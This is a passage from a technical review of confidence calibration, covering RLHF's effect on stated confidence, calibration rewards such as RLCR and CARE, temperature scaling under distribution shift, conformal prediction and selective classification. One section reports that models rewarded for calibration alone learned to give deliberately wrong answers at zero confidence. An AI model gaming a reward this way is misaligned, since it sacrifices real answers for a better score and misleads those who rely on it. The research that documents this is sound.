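$$0.7\pi + 0.3(1-\pi) = 0.3 + 0.4\pi$$

Expected reward is highest at $\pi = 1$, whereas the log-likelihood used in pre-training is highest at $\pi = 0.7$. RLHF usually includes a penalty for departing from the earlier model, which slows this change but may not limit it much. With a penalty weight $\beta$, the optimal odds of A are the earlier odds of 7 to 3 multiplied by $e^{0.4/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.1$, this raises the probability of A from 70% to 99.2%.

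OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report described the pre-trained model as well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and showed that calibration worsened after post-training. Other researchers found that year that the stated confidence of RLHF models was better calibrated than their token probabilities, as Damani and colleagues note.

Stated confidence is still too high in more recent models. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten answers per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 50%, and most wrong answers also had high confidence. These are small open models, so the result may not apply to the largest commercial ones, although GPT-5.2's stated confidences also cluster at values such as 95 and 100.

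### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Damani and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what could be wrong with it, and a confidence $q$. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, while a wrong one at 90% loses 0.81. If the answer has a true chance $p$ of being right, the expected squared error is $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, as for the Brier score. The expected reward is therefore

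$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - \left[(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)\right] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero only when $q = p$, and the expected reward is then $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Both parts of the reward matter, as does the upper limit on the penalty. The table compares RLCR with a reward for calibration alone and with one that uses the log-likelihood instead of the squared error.

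| Answer and stated confidence | RLCR | Squared error only | Correctness plus log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% chance of being right, states 70% | 0.49 | −0.21 | 0.09 |
| 70% chance of being right, states 100% | 0.40 | −0.30 | minus infinity |
| 50% chance of being right, states 50% | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.19 |
| Deliberately wrong, states 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a model is rewarded only for calibration, its best choice is to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, its accuracy fell to zero and its calibration was perfect. If the reward uses the log-likelihood, the model does better by answering wrongly on purpose unless it has at least about a 65% chance of being right. In a guessing game with five options, a model trained with this reward returned an invalid option almost every time. This did not happen on HotpotQA, where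 accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for RLCR.

The weight on correctness also matters. If a right answer earned only half a point, the expected reward at $q = p$ would be $p(p - 0.5)$, and a deliberately wrong answer would score higher on average than any answer with less than a 50% chance of being right.

### Familiar and new tasks

The derivation identifies the best behaviour on the training questions, but it does not guarantee that training will find that behaviour or that confidence will stay accurate on other kinds of question. Damani and colleagues tested whether each happens with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. They trained one version on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, removing one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of them so that the model would often lack information. They trained another on 15,000 mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with ECE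 in brackets.

| Training | HotpotQA | Six new tasks | Mathematics | Five new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pre-training | 39.7 (53) | 53.3 (40) | 56.1 (39) | 47.8 (45) |
| Correctness reward | 63.0 (37) | 53.9 (46) | 72.9 (26) | 52.5 (49) |
| Correctness reward and a separate confidence model | 63.0 (7) | 53.9 (24) | 72.9 (10) | 52.5 (33) |
| RLCR | 62.1 (3) | 56.2 (21) | 72.7 (10) | 50.9 (25) |

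RLCR nearly matched the accuracy of ordinary reward training on familiar tasks and greatly improved calibration. It also did at least as well as the separate confidence model, which requires running a second network of the same size. On new tasks, RLCR's ECE was roughly half that of ordinary reward training, but with an error of 21 to 25 points, its stated confidence was still far from reliable.

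The average also combines overconfidence on some tasks with underconfidence on others. After training on HotpotQA, the RLCR model answered 91% of CommonsenseQA questions correctly, with an ECE of 30%. Because only 9% of its answers were wrong, overconfidence can account for at most 9 of those 30 points, so the model was mainly underconfident. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, it answered 12% correctly with an ECE of 34%, so it must have been mainly overconfident. If it was only underconfident on CommonsenseQA and only overconfident on SimpleQA, its average confidence was about 61% on the first and 46% on the second, a drop of 15 points compared with a 79-point drop in accuracy.

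On CommonsenseQA, the model trained for correctness alone looked much better calibrated, with an ECE of 9%. Its stated confidence was between 85% and 100% on every dataset, and CommonsenseQA was easy enough that its accuracy was close to that.

Damani and colleagues also checked whether the model's confidence in different answers was consistent. They sampled several answers to the same question and added up the average confidence in each distinct answer. Only one answer can be right, so the total should not exceed 100%. The total was usually close to 100% on HotpotQA. On new tasks it often exceeded 100%, though by less than with ordinary reward training.

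Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis. When the RLCR model skipped the analysis, its ECE on new tasks rose from 21% to 26%, and it wrote about 40% fewer tokens. Asking the ordinary model to write the same kind of analysis reduced its ECE only from 46% to 39%.

RLCR also improved calibration in two other models. With OLMo-2-7B, ECE on HotpotQA was 9%, compared with 38% for the correctness reward. With Qwen3-8B, it was 23%, compared with 36%, so calibration remained poor even on the familiar task.

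A variant trained on 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis before the mathematics training had the lowest ECE on new tasks, at 18%, but its accuracy there dropped to 43.8%. The model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field, apparently because it had been trained on numerical answers. Adding one sentence to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%, but ECE also rose, to 21%.

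### Why the stated numbers hardly change

In *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026) retested the published RLCR models after adjusting each model's confidence with a two-parameter curve fitted on questions from its training task. ECE on new tasks was 27.4% for RLCR and 27.9% for the correctness reward when both models had trained on HotpotQA, and 25.7% for both when they had trained on mathematics. Much of RLCR's advantage in ECE on new tasks therefore seems to come from lower overall confidence.

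On new tasks, the HotpotQA-trained RLCR model was still better than the ordinary one at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The probability that a right answer had the higher confidence was 68% for the RLCR model and 50%, the same as chance, for the ordinary one.

The ranking is also coarse, because RLCR models state only a few round confidence values, and no threshold can separate answers that share the same value. Rodriguez and Rohrbach measured coverage, the largest share of questions a model could answer while keeping its error rate on those answers at or below 5%. RLCR's coverage was 34.7% on HotpotQA but only 0.8% on mathematics.

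Wang and colleagues trace the lack of variety to how reinforcement learning explores. A model receives rewards only for the confidence values it writes, and before training it writes mostly high ones. If it writes value $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, and that value has expected reward $u_i$, the gradient for the value's logit is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - \bar u)$$

where $\bar u$ is the average reward over all values. Take a question that the model answers correctly half the time. The expected squared-error reward is −0.25 for stating 50% and −0.41 for stating 90%. If the model states 50% only one time in a hundred and 90% otherwise, the gradient towards 50% is about 0.0016. If it stated each value half the time, the gradient would be 0.04, or 25 times as large.

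Their experiment with Qwen3-8B fits this account. RLCR lowered ECE during training, but it did not better separate right from wrong answers by confidence, and the model kept using few distinct confidence values. From the easier to the harder of two mathematics benchmarks, accuracy fell by 39.1% but average confidence fell by only 9.7%. Damani and colleagues found better ranking with the same model, but they trained it on HotpotQA, so the failure may depend on the task.

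*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports an attempt that failed more completely. Over 437 training steps on trivia questions, Qwen3-14B's average confidence stayed between 91% and 93% while its accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The runs were only lightly tuned, so they are weak evidence against RLCR, but they do show that the reward does not work automatically.

### Competing methods

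Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, gives the model a wider range of confidence values before reinforcement learning begins. It samples 50 answers to each training question and sets the target confidence for each answer to

$$0.5 \times \text{share of the 50 answers that are right} + 0.5 \times c$$

If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the target confidence is 80% for each right answer and 30% for each wrong one, which averages to the actual success rate of 60%. Since 61% of all targets are 0% or 100%, CalibSFT draws the same number of examples for each target value. It then trains the model to state the target confidence for every answer, but to imitate the reasoning only for right answers. Wang and colleagues report that, across 16 benchmarks, starting from this model improved calibration and ranking for all five reinforcement learning methods they tested, with similar accuracy.

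Rodriguez and Rohrbach changed the reward instead. Their method, CARE, pools hundreds of answers to different questions and sorts them by confidence. For each of seven error tolerances between 0 and 25%, it finds the confidence threshold $\tau$ that accepts as many answers as possible within that tolerance. An answer with confidence $q$ then receives

$$(2c-1)\,\mathrm{sign}(q-\tau)\,(q-\tau)^2$$

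With a threshold of 50%, the model gains 0.04 for a right answer given at 70% confidence and loses 0.04 for one given at 30%. Two further rewards encourage it to use many different confidence values.

CARE raised coverage at 5% error from 0.8% to 42.4% on mathematics and from 34.7% to 74.7% on HotpotQA. When training used HotpotQA, CARE raised coverage on new tasks from 12.3% to 23.6%. These figures use the best threshold in hindsight, which a developer could not identify without labels from the new task. With the smaller model Gemma 4 E2B, coverage on those new tasks was 5.0% with CARE and 7.8% with RLCR.

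As the derivation shows, RLCR's expected reward is highest at $q = p$, so it does not push every confidence towards 0 or 1, which is how Rodriguez and Rohrbach explain RLCR's weakness. CARE's own coverage reward does favour extremes for a fixed threshold, because its expected value rises with $q$ when $p$ is above one half and falls with $q$ when $p$ is below it. The rewards for variety probably prevent this by making the highest values scarce, so that the answers most likely to be right gain most from them. Consistent with this, removing one of the two variety rewards cut coverage on mathematics from 42.4% to 20.1%. CARE's confidences are therefore better suited to ranking answers than to estimating the chance that one is right.

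Researchers have proposed other ways of obtaining confidence from reasoning models. *RL-ARC* (2026) also asks the model for its confidence in the reasoning and uses that in training. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) replaces the written number with a differentiable readout, which a proper scoring rule can train directly, so training doesn't depend on the model sampling a useful value. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) trains models to produce a distribution over several answers, which would help a doctor who needs the most likely alternatives as well as the first diagnosis.

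### Answers that are hard to check

All of these rewards depend on judging whether an answer is right. A program can judge arithmetic, multiple-choice answers and short factual answers, though it can make mistakes even on these. Damani and colleagues restricted their mathematics training to problems with numerical answers because errors in automatic checking can make training unstable.

What a stated confidence means also depends on how answers are checked. On 1,000 HotpotQA questions, Damani and colleagues counted 62% of the RLCR model's answers as right, using exact matches to the reference text. Rodriguez and Rohrbach had a language model grade the answers and counted 86% as right. A model calibrated to exact matching would be 24 points underconfident under the language model's grading.

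Summaries, legal advice, treatment plans and research proposals have no single reference answer. A long medical answer may contain ten correct statements and one dangerous one, so a single confidence in the whole answer has no obvious meaning. Developers could have people or another language model grade such answers, but the stated confidence would then estimate the chance that the grader approves, even when the answer is persuasive but wrong. Other answers can be checked only later, or only for some people. For example, a biopsy can confirm cancer, but patients whom a model confidently calls healthy may never get a biopsy, so the data used to reward the model may omit its most dangerous errors.

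## Recalibration after training and how it interacts with the training method

Recalibration adjusts a trained model's probabilities using a calibration set, which consists of labelled examples the model did not train on. It can follow any training method, takes little computation, and works well on in-distribution data. On shifted data, how well it works depends on how closely the calibration set resembles the new data, and some training methods make it less effective.

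### A temperature suits one level of accuracy

With temperature scaling, the softmax becomes

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j/T}}$$

Take a scan with logits of 4 for "tumour", 1 for "cyst" and 0 for "healthy".

| Temperature | Tumour | Cyst | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 1 (no change) | 93.6% | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 73.6% | 16.4% | 10.0% |
| 4 | 54.3% | 25.7% | 20.0% |

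The developer fits $T$ by minimising the negative log-likelihood (NLL) on the calibration set. Suppose there are two classes, the winning logit leads by $m$ on every scan, and a share $a$ of the answers are right. The NLL is then lowest when the scaled confidence equals $a$, which happens at

$$T = \frac{m}{\ln\frac{a}{1-a}}$$

The best temperature therefore depends on accuracy. For example, the lead might be 4 at the training hospital, where the model is right 95% of the time, and 3 at a new hospital, where it is right 80% of the time.

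| Temperature | Fitted on | Confidence at the training hospital (95% right) | Confidence at the new hospital (80% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 98% | 95% |
| 1.36 | Training hospital | 95% | 90% |
| 2.16 | New hospital | 86% | 80% |

The temperature fitted at the training hospital leaves the model 10 points overconfident at the new hospital, and refitting it there fixes that but makes the model 9 points underconfident at the training hospital. One temperature would suit both hospitals only if the lead at the new hospital fell to 1.9, and nothing in ordinary training causes that.

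In *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift*, Zou, Deng and Zheng (2023) showed that a model's accuracy on the calibration set affects how well recalibration works, even when the kind of image stays the same. They built calibration sets from one pool of ImageNet images, varying the share that the model misclassified, then fitted a temperature to each set and tested each temperature on other ImageNet images. The model was well calibrated when its accuracy on the calibration set was close to its accuracy on the original pool, about 79%, and poorly calibrated when the two were far apart.

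### Recalibration methods meant for shifted data

One remedy is to make the calibration images harder. *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (Salvador, Voleti and colleagues, 2021) pixelates them at five levels of severity, which gives six labelled sets including the originals. The paper's simpler method fits one temperature to all six sets together. This improved calibration under strong corruption but worsened it under mild corruption, as we would expect from the hospital example.

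The adaptive method fits a temperature to each set. For a batch of unlabelled new images, it uses the temperature from the set whose average confidence is closest to the batch's. On ImageNet-Sketch, which contains black-and-white drawings of the ImageNet classes, expected calibration error (ECE) was 22.3% without recalibration, 16.1% with ordinary temperature scaling, 15.9% with the pooled temperature and 10.7% with the adaptive method. Two methods based on importance weights raised it to 38.8% and 52.2%.

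Zou and colleagues' method, ACE, does not alter any images. It fits one temperature to the ordinary calibration set and another to a hard subset with ten wrong answers for every right one. It then blends the two:

$$\frac{1}{T} = \frac{\alpha}{T_{\text{easy}}} + \frac{1-\alpha}{T_{\text{hard}}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{average confidence on the new images}}{\text{average confidence on the calibration set}}$$

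If average confidence drops from 80% to 60%, $\alpha$ is 0.75, and temperatures of 1.25 and 5 combine to give 1.54. With a 152-layer network on ImageNet-Sketch, ECE was 24.6% without recalibration, 15.8% with temperature scaling and 10.4% with ACE. Calibration on ordinary ImageNet images hardly changed, because $\alpha$ is close to 1 on those images.

ACE and the adaptive method both work only if average confidence falls when accuracy does. In the earlier pneumonia example, where the model relied on a metal marker, accuracy fell from 90% to 50% but confidence fell only from 90% to 87%. ACE would compute an $\alpha$ of 0.97 and barely change the temperature. A similar problem seems to have occurred in Salvador and colleagues' tests on Office-Home, where their adaptive method had an average ECE of 14.3%, against 13.9% for ordinary temperature scaling. In four of the twelve pairs of styles,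 the two methods had exactly the same ECE, so the adaptive method evidently selected the undamaged images, even for a pair with an ECE of 28%. These models had also trained on unlabelled images of the new style, which may have kept their confidence high.

Other methods choose a temperature for each input. Energy-based calibration, as Roschewitz and colleagues describe it, starts from the ordinary temperature $T_0$ and adjusts it using the energy $E(x)$ of the logits:

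$$T(x) = T_0 - \theta_1 P_{\text{right}}(E(x)) + \theta_2 P_{\text{wrong}}(E(x))$$

$P_{\text{right}}$ is a bell curve fitted to the energies of correctly classified images, and $P_{\text{wrong}}$ is one fitted to the energies of misclassified images and some unrelated images. When $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are positive, an image whose energy is typical of errors gets a higher temperature and so a lower confidence. But energy depends only on the logits, so the method cannot detect a wrong answer whose logits look like those of a right one.

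Density-aware calibration adjusts the temperature according to how far an image's features lie from their nearest neighbours in several layers of the network. Developers can combine it with most other recalibration methods. It may share a problem with other density methods, which is that unusual images are not necessarily hard to classify.

In *Approaching Test Time Augmentation in the Context of Uncertainty Calibration*, Conde, Barros and colleagues (2023) combine a model's prediction for each test image with its predictions for altered copies, such as flipped, cropped or brightened ones, using weights learned on a validation set. If the combination would change the model's answer, the method reduces the copies' share until it no longer does. They report that the method beat established recalibration methods in most of their tests, which included two kinds of distribution shift.

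### Testing the combinations on natural shifts

Energy-based calibration became known for its results on corrupted images. Roschewitz and colleagues tested whether it and nine other recalibration methods help under natural shifts, and whether the benefit depends on how the model was trained. They trained 420 models for eight image tasks. In the medical tasks, the shifts came from new mammography scanners, a second source of chest X-rays, different stains on tissue slides (Camelyon17), and retinal photographs from other countries, some taken with mobile phones. The other tasks covered new wildlife camera sites (iWildCam), new subgroups within familiar classes (Living17 and Entity30), and a change from photographs to drawings and paintings (DomainNet).

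They compared five training objectives: cross-entropy, label smoothing, an entropy penalty, focal loss, and label smoothing combined with the entropy penalty. They fixed the smoothing strength at 0.05 and the entropy penalty strength at 0.1 for all tasks, because a developer has no shifted test set to tune them on.

Without recalibration, label smoothing plus the entropy penalty did best on shifted data. Among models trained from scratch, it had the lowest ECE on seven of the eight tasks and the lowest Brier score on six. On Living17 and Entity30, its ECE was half that of cross-entropy. Neither method alone was as consistent.

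After recalibration, no training objective consistently beat cross-entropy. Including unrelated images in the calibration set mattered much more. Roschewitz and colleagues added about one photograph of a texture for every ten ordinary calibration images, labelled as equally likely to belong to every class. Recalibration methods that used these photographs had the lowest calibration error under shift in every task, whatever the training objective. When all the methods used the same texture images, they did not differ significantly, and plain temperature scaling did at least as well as energy-based calibration. The advantage of energy-based calibration therefore probably comes from its unrelated images rather than its separate temperature for each input.

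The hospital example suggests why pictures of textures improve calibration on mammograms. Suppose the calibration set has 1,000 scans from the training hospital and 100 texture images, and the winning logit leads by 4 on both. Labelling each texture half "tumour" and half "healthy" lowers the apparent accuracy from 95% to 91%, so the fitted temperature rises from 1.36 to 1.74. Confidence at the new hospital then falls from 90% to 85%, which halves the calibration error there. At the training hospital it falls from 95% to 91%, which leaves the model 4 points underconfident.

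In this example, the textures help simply because the network is wrongly confident about them. That fits the finding that they helped whether or not they resembled the task's images. It also fits the finding that better calibration under shift came with worse in-distribution calibration on five of the eight tasks. The best ratio of textures to ordinary images varied between tasks, and a developer cannot work it out without knowing how far accuracy will fall.

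Adding density-aware calibration helped substantially on mammograms, made calibration worse on Camelyon17 with some recalibration methods, and changed little on several other tasks.

Most of these findings also held for classifiers fine-tuned from foundation models (large networks with broad pre-training). These classifiers were clearly better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch, even those with energy-based calibration. Among models trained from scratch, calibration tended to get worse as size increased. A Vision Transformer also did better with pre-training than the same design without it, so the gain comes from pre-training rather than size. Recalibration with textures still improved the fine-tuned models.

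### Recalibrating an ensemble

Roschewitz and colleagues also built ensembles of three models. Whichever recalibration method they used, the ensembles were better calibrated under shift than their members. Fitting a temperature to each member before averaging gave lower ECE on shifted data, while fitting one temperature to the average usually gave lower ECE on in-distribution data.

Averaging lowers confidence, which probably explains the difference. Suppose three ensemble members each have 95% confidence and are right 95% of the time on scans from the training hospital, while their average prediction has 93% confidence but is right 96% of the time. A temperature fitted to the average would be about 0.8, which raises confidence to 96%. The developer would then use the same temperature at the new hospital, where the lower confidence would have been useful.

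Texture images often made ensembles worse, both in-distribution and on the shifted retina, mammogram and Camelyon17 images. Texture images and averaging both lower confidence, so together they may lower it too far. The best results overall came from fine-tuning foundation models, fitting an ordinary temperature to each one and then averaging them. Even this method does not check whether the final confidence matches accuracy at a particular new hospital.

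### Are penalised models harder to recalibrate?

*When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) found that label smoothing calibrated image classifiers about as well as temperature scaling did, which suggested that developers who used label smoothing could skip recalibration. Wang, Feng and Zhang argued in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) that developers would do better to train without label smoothing and then recalibrate, because a penalty on confidence improves the raw probabilities but destroys information that recalibration needs.

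As in an earlier example, suppose two models are each right on 99% of easy scans and 79% of hard ones, or 95% overall at the training hospital. The first model's logits are twice as large as they should be, so its confidence is 99.99% on easy scans and 93% on hard ones. A temperature of 2 corrects both. The second model was trained with a penalty that made its confidence 95% on every scan. Its ECE is zero, but no temperature can give its easy and hard scans different confidences. At a new hospital where 95% of the scans are hard, the first model's confidence with a temperature of 2 averages 80%, matching its accuracy, while the second model's confidence is still 95%.

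Wang and colleagues compared the losses on three image datasets and 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online posts. Each cell gives ECE in per cent before and after temperature scaling.

| Training loss | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 20 Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 3.0 → 0.7 | 6.4 → 1.0 | 19.5 → 1.4 | 20.8 → 3.1 |
| Label smoothing | 1.8 → 1.4 | 2.7 → 2.5 | 2.3 → 1.4 | 5.9 → 5.2 |
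| Focal loss | 1.0 → 0.8 | 3.0 → 1.4 | 2.3 → 2.1 | 3.8 → 3.8 |

Cross-entropy did worst everywhere before scaling and best or tied for best after it. The comparison is slightly unfair to the penalties because Wang and colleagues chose each penalty's strength by its ECE on the test data before scaling, and a weaker penalty might have scaled better. The tests also used only in-distribution data, and ECE does not measure whether a model separates easy cases from hard ones.

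Roschewitz and colleagues' results on natural shifts support only part of the argument. Recalibration made confidence penalties unnecessary, but cross-entropy was not consistently better than the penalised models. With nearly every recalibration method, the differences between training objectives were not significant.

Horowitz and Gal provide a better test of lost information because they tuned every method by NLL, which also depends on how well a model separates its cases. After temperature scaling, label smoothing had a higher NLL than cross-entropy in seven of their eight image and tabular settings, including CIFAR-10 with a 50-layer network (0.219 against 0.186). But focal loss had a lower NLL than cross-entropy in all four CIFAR settings, though the difference was tiny in two of them, and a higher NLL in the other four settings. The objection therefore looks sound for label smoothing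 on images, but it does not apply to penalties in general.

*Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* (2023) confirms that models trained with mixup can be worse calibrated after temperature scaling than models trained the ordinary way, though mixup kept its advantage in Zhang and colleagues' test on Camelyon17.

### Neighbourhood smoothing

A training method can also correct errors that a temperature cannot. Horowitz and Gal designed NeSCal, their penalty on disagreement between neighbouring examples, to do this. After a warm-up period, it links each training example to the ten others whose features are most similar, and adds a penalty to the cross-entropy:

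$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \frac{\lambda}{|E|}\sum_{(i,j)\in E}\tfrac{1}{2}\Bigl[\mathrm{KL}(p_i\|m_{ij}) + \mathrm{KL}(p_j\|m_{ij})\Bigr], \qquad m_{ij} = \frac{p_i+p_j}{2}$$

Here $E$ is the set of links, $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the predictions for two linked examples, and the weight $\lambda$ shrinks during the rest of training. Suppose two similar scans each have a 90% chance of being classified correctly, but the model's confidence is 99% for one and 89% for the other. No single temperature corrects both. If the penalty moves both confidences to 94%, the errors change from +9 and −1 points to +4 and +4, and a slightly higher temperature can remove the remaining error.

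After temperature scaling, NeSCal had a lower NLL than cross-entropy in all eleven of Horowitz and Gal's settings, and the lowest of all the training methods in seven of the eight image and tabular settings. On CIFAR-100 with a 50-layer network, its NLL was 0.794, compared with 0.849 for cross-entropy. Linking random examples instead of neighbours gave worse results in all three tests, so the choice of neighbours matters. Before scaling, the gains over cross-entropy were between 4% and 12% on images but at most 1.3% on text and tables, where the models had less freedom to adapt their features.

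These results contradict the idea that improving probabilities during training must leave less room for recalibration to improve them. However, the method's developers reported these results and tested shift using corrupted inputs, so it is unclear whether the advantage would hold at a new hospital.

### Sets of answers instead of probabilities

Conformal prediction avoids the need for accurate probabilities by returning a set of possible answers. For each of $n$ calibration examples, the developer computes a score $s_i = 1 - p_{y_i}(x_i)$, which is high when the model gave the correct class a low probability. To include the correct answer at least 90% of the time, she sorts the scores and takes the one at position $0.9(n+1)$, rounded up, as the limit $q$. The set for a new input is

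$$C(x) = \{k : 1 - p_k(x) \le q\}$$

With 999 calibration scans, $q$ is the 900th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the set contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. A poor model produces larger sets, but the guarantee holds for any model:

$$P\bigl(y \in C(x)\bigr) \ge 0.9$$

Researchers call this probability "coverage", which is different from the coverage of a selective classifier. It is an average over all patients and over random draws of the calibration set, so it doesn't guarantee the same coverage within any one group. For example, if 80% of scans are easy, the prediction sets could contain the correct diagnosis for 99% of easy scans and only 54% of hard ones, and the average would still be 90%.

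The proof assumes that the new example is exchangeable with the calibration examples, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. If 95% of the scans at a new hospital are hard, the same sets contain the correct diagnosis for only 56% of its patients.

Under covariate shift, importance weights can restore the guarantee. The developer gives each calibration score its importance weight and sets the limit $q$ at the point below which 90% of the total weight lies. The total includes the weight of the new input, whose unknown score the method treats as infinite. In the earlier example with a single child among 1,000 scans, the child's scan had a weight of 500 and the 999 adults' scans about 500 in total. A new child's scan would add another 500, so about a third of the weight would lie at infinity. The limit $q$ would then be infinite, and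 the set would contain every diagnosis, which keeps the guarantee but gives the doctor no information. The method also requires accurate weights and an unchanged $P(y \mid x)$.

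## Why better calibration is not enough for decisions with costly errors

A small calibration error can do serious harm if it changes a hospital's decisions on scans where mistakes matter most, while a large error may not change any decisions.

### A threshold set by costs

Suppose a wrong answer costs 100 and a referral to a radiologist costs 1. If the model's answer is wrong with probability $p$, acting on it costs $100p$ on average, so the hospital should act only when

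$$p < \frac{\text{cost of a referral}}{\text{cost of an error}} = 1\%$$

This assumes the radiologist is always right. If she is wrong on 2% of such scans, the expected loss from a referral is 3, and the threshold rises to 3%.

The table shows a model that is overconfident on a few scans that look clear and underconfident on the rest.

| Scans | Stated error rate | True error rate | Contribution to ECE | Cost per scan if the hospital follows the model | Cost per scan if it refers them all |
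|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apparently clear (10% of scans) | 0.5% | 3% | 0.25 points | 3 | 1 |
| Doubtful (90% of scans) | 30% | 10% | 18 points | 1 | 1 |

Nearly all of the ECE comes from the doubtful scans, which the hospital should refer whether their error rate is 30% or 10%. A training method that corrected the error estimates for these scans would cut ECE from 18.25 points to 0.25 without changing any decisions. The remaining 0.25 points come from the clear scans and triple their cost.

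Seligmann and colleagues argue that overconfidence is worse than underconfidence when people use confidence to decide whether to trust a prediction. With these costs, a needless referral from an underconfident model costs at most 1 per scan, while a confident mistake costs 100.

Different mistakes can also have different costs. Suppose a missed tumour costs 100, a false alarm costs 5, and a referral still costs 1. If the probability of a tumour is $p$, the expected cost is $100p$ for answering "healthy" and $5(1-p)$ for answering "tumour". The hospital should accept "healthy" when $p$ is below 1%, accept "tumour" when $p$ is above 80%, and refer everything in between. It would act on a tumour prediction made with 85% confidence but not on a "healthy" prediction made with 98% confidence, so a single confidence threshold cannot describe the right policy.

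### Selective risk and the risk-coverage curve

A selective classifier accepts an answer if its confidence $g(x)$ is at least a threshold $\tau$. Its selective risk is the error rate on the answers it accepts:

$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = P\bigl(g(x) \ge \tau\bigr), \qquad \text{risk}(\tau) = P\bigl(\hat y \ne y \mid g(x) \ge \tau\bigr)$$

Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage and, if confidence is informative, also lowers selective risk. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every threshold. The area under this curve (AURC) is the selective risk averaged over all coverage levels, so lower is better.

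Calibration and selective risk can come apart completely. Suppose two models each make 50 errors on 1,000 scans.

| | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | ECE | Coverage at 1% risk | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 95% | 0 | 0 | 0.050 |
| Model B | 65% | 55% | 36 points | 95% | 0.001 |

Model A is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help decide which scans to refer. Referring every scan below 60% confidence removes all of Model B's errors, even though the model is badly underconfident. The curve depends only on how the scans rank by confidence.

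Calibration still helps the hospital choose a threshold. If a model is calibrated, its answers with at least 99% confidence are wrong at most 1% of the time, so the hospital can set the threshold directly from the costs. With Model B, the hospital would need labelled scans to find that 60% is the right threshold. But calibration does not guarantee that any answers will reach 99% confidence, and none of Model A's do.

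Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real models with an ideal one that accepts all its correct answers before any wrong ones. If overall accuracy is $a$, the ideal model's accuracy at coverage $c$ is 100% up to $c = a$ and $a/c$ beyond that. They trace the gap between a real model and this ideal to five sources: ambiguous inputs, a model too simple for the task, poor ranking, small samples, and a remainder that includes distribution shift.

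Recalibration does little to improve the ranking of scans by confidence. Any adjustment that preserves the order accepts the same scans at each level of coverage. Temperature scaling never changes the order with two classes, but it can with more, because confidence then also depends on how many plausible alternatives the top class has. Suppose one scan's top logit is 1 above that of a single plausible alternative, and another's is 2.2 above each of three alternatives. At a temperature of 1, their confidences are 73% and 75%. At a temperature of 2, they are 62% and 50%, so the order reverses. Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling clearly improved ECE on CIFAR-100 but left the gap almost unchanged, while ensembles of five networks reduced it most.

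They also connect ranking to multicalibration, which leads to a practical test. A developer can train a second model to predict which of the first model's answers are wrong. If the second model predicts errors better than the first model's own confidence does, the ranking can still be improved. Their analysis counts all errors equally, so it would need to be extended for cases where a missed tumour does more harm than a false alarm.

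### How label smoothing damages the ranking

Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, found that label smoothing makes selective risk worse. Let $\alpha$ be the share of each label that smoothing spreads over the $K$ classes, and $\eta_k$ the true probability of class $k$ for some input. The slope of the smoothed loss with respect to that class's logit differs from the slope of cross-entropy by

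$$\alpha\left(\eta_k - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

For the class the model predicts, $\eta_k$ is the probability that the prediction is right, or $1 - P_{\text{error}}$. Smoothing therefore adds a downward push on the top logit of

$$\alpha\left(1 - P_{\text{error}} - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

With 1,000 classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, label smoothing's extra downward push is 0.099 for a prediction with a 1% chance of being wrong and 0.040 for one with a 60% chance. If both start with the same confidence, smoothing lowers the more reliable prediction about two and a half times as strongly, so the less reliable one ends up ranked above it.

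This matters because real networks fit some regions of the data much better than others, so inputs with similar confidence can have very different chances of error. If the network fitted every input equally well and reached the exact minimum of the smoothed loss, every top probability would be lower but their order would not change. The argument concerns gradients during training and does not prove what happens on new inputs, but measurements on held-out images agree with it. Among predictions with the same softmax confidence, the smoothed network's top logit tended to be higher when the prediction was wrong, while with cross-entropy, right and wrong predictions had similar top logits.

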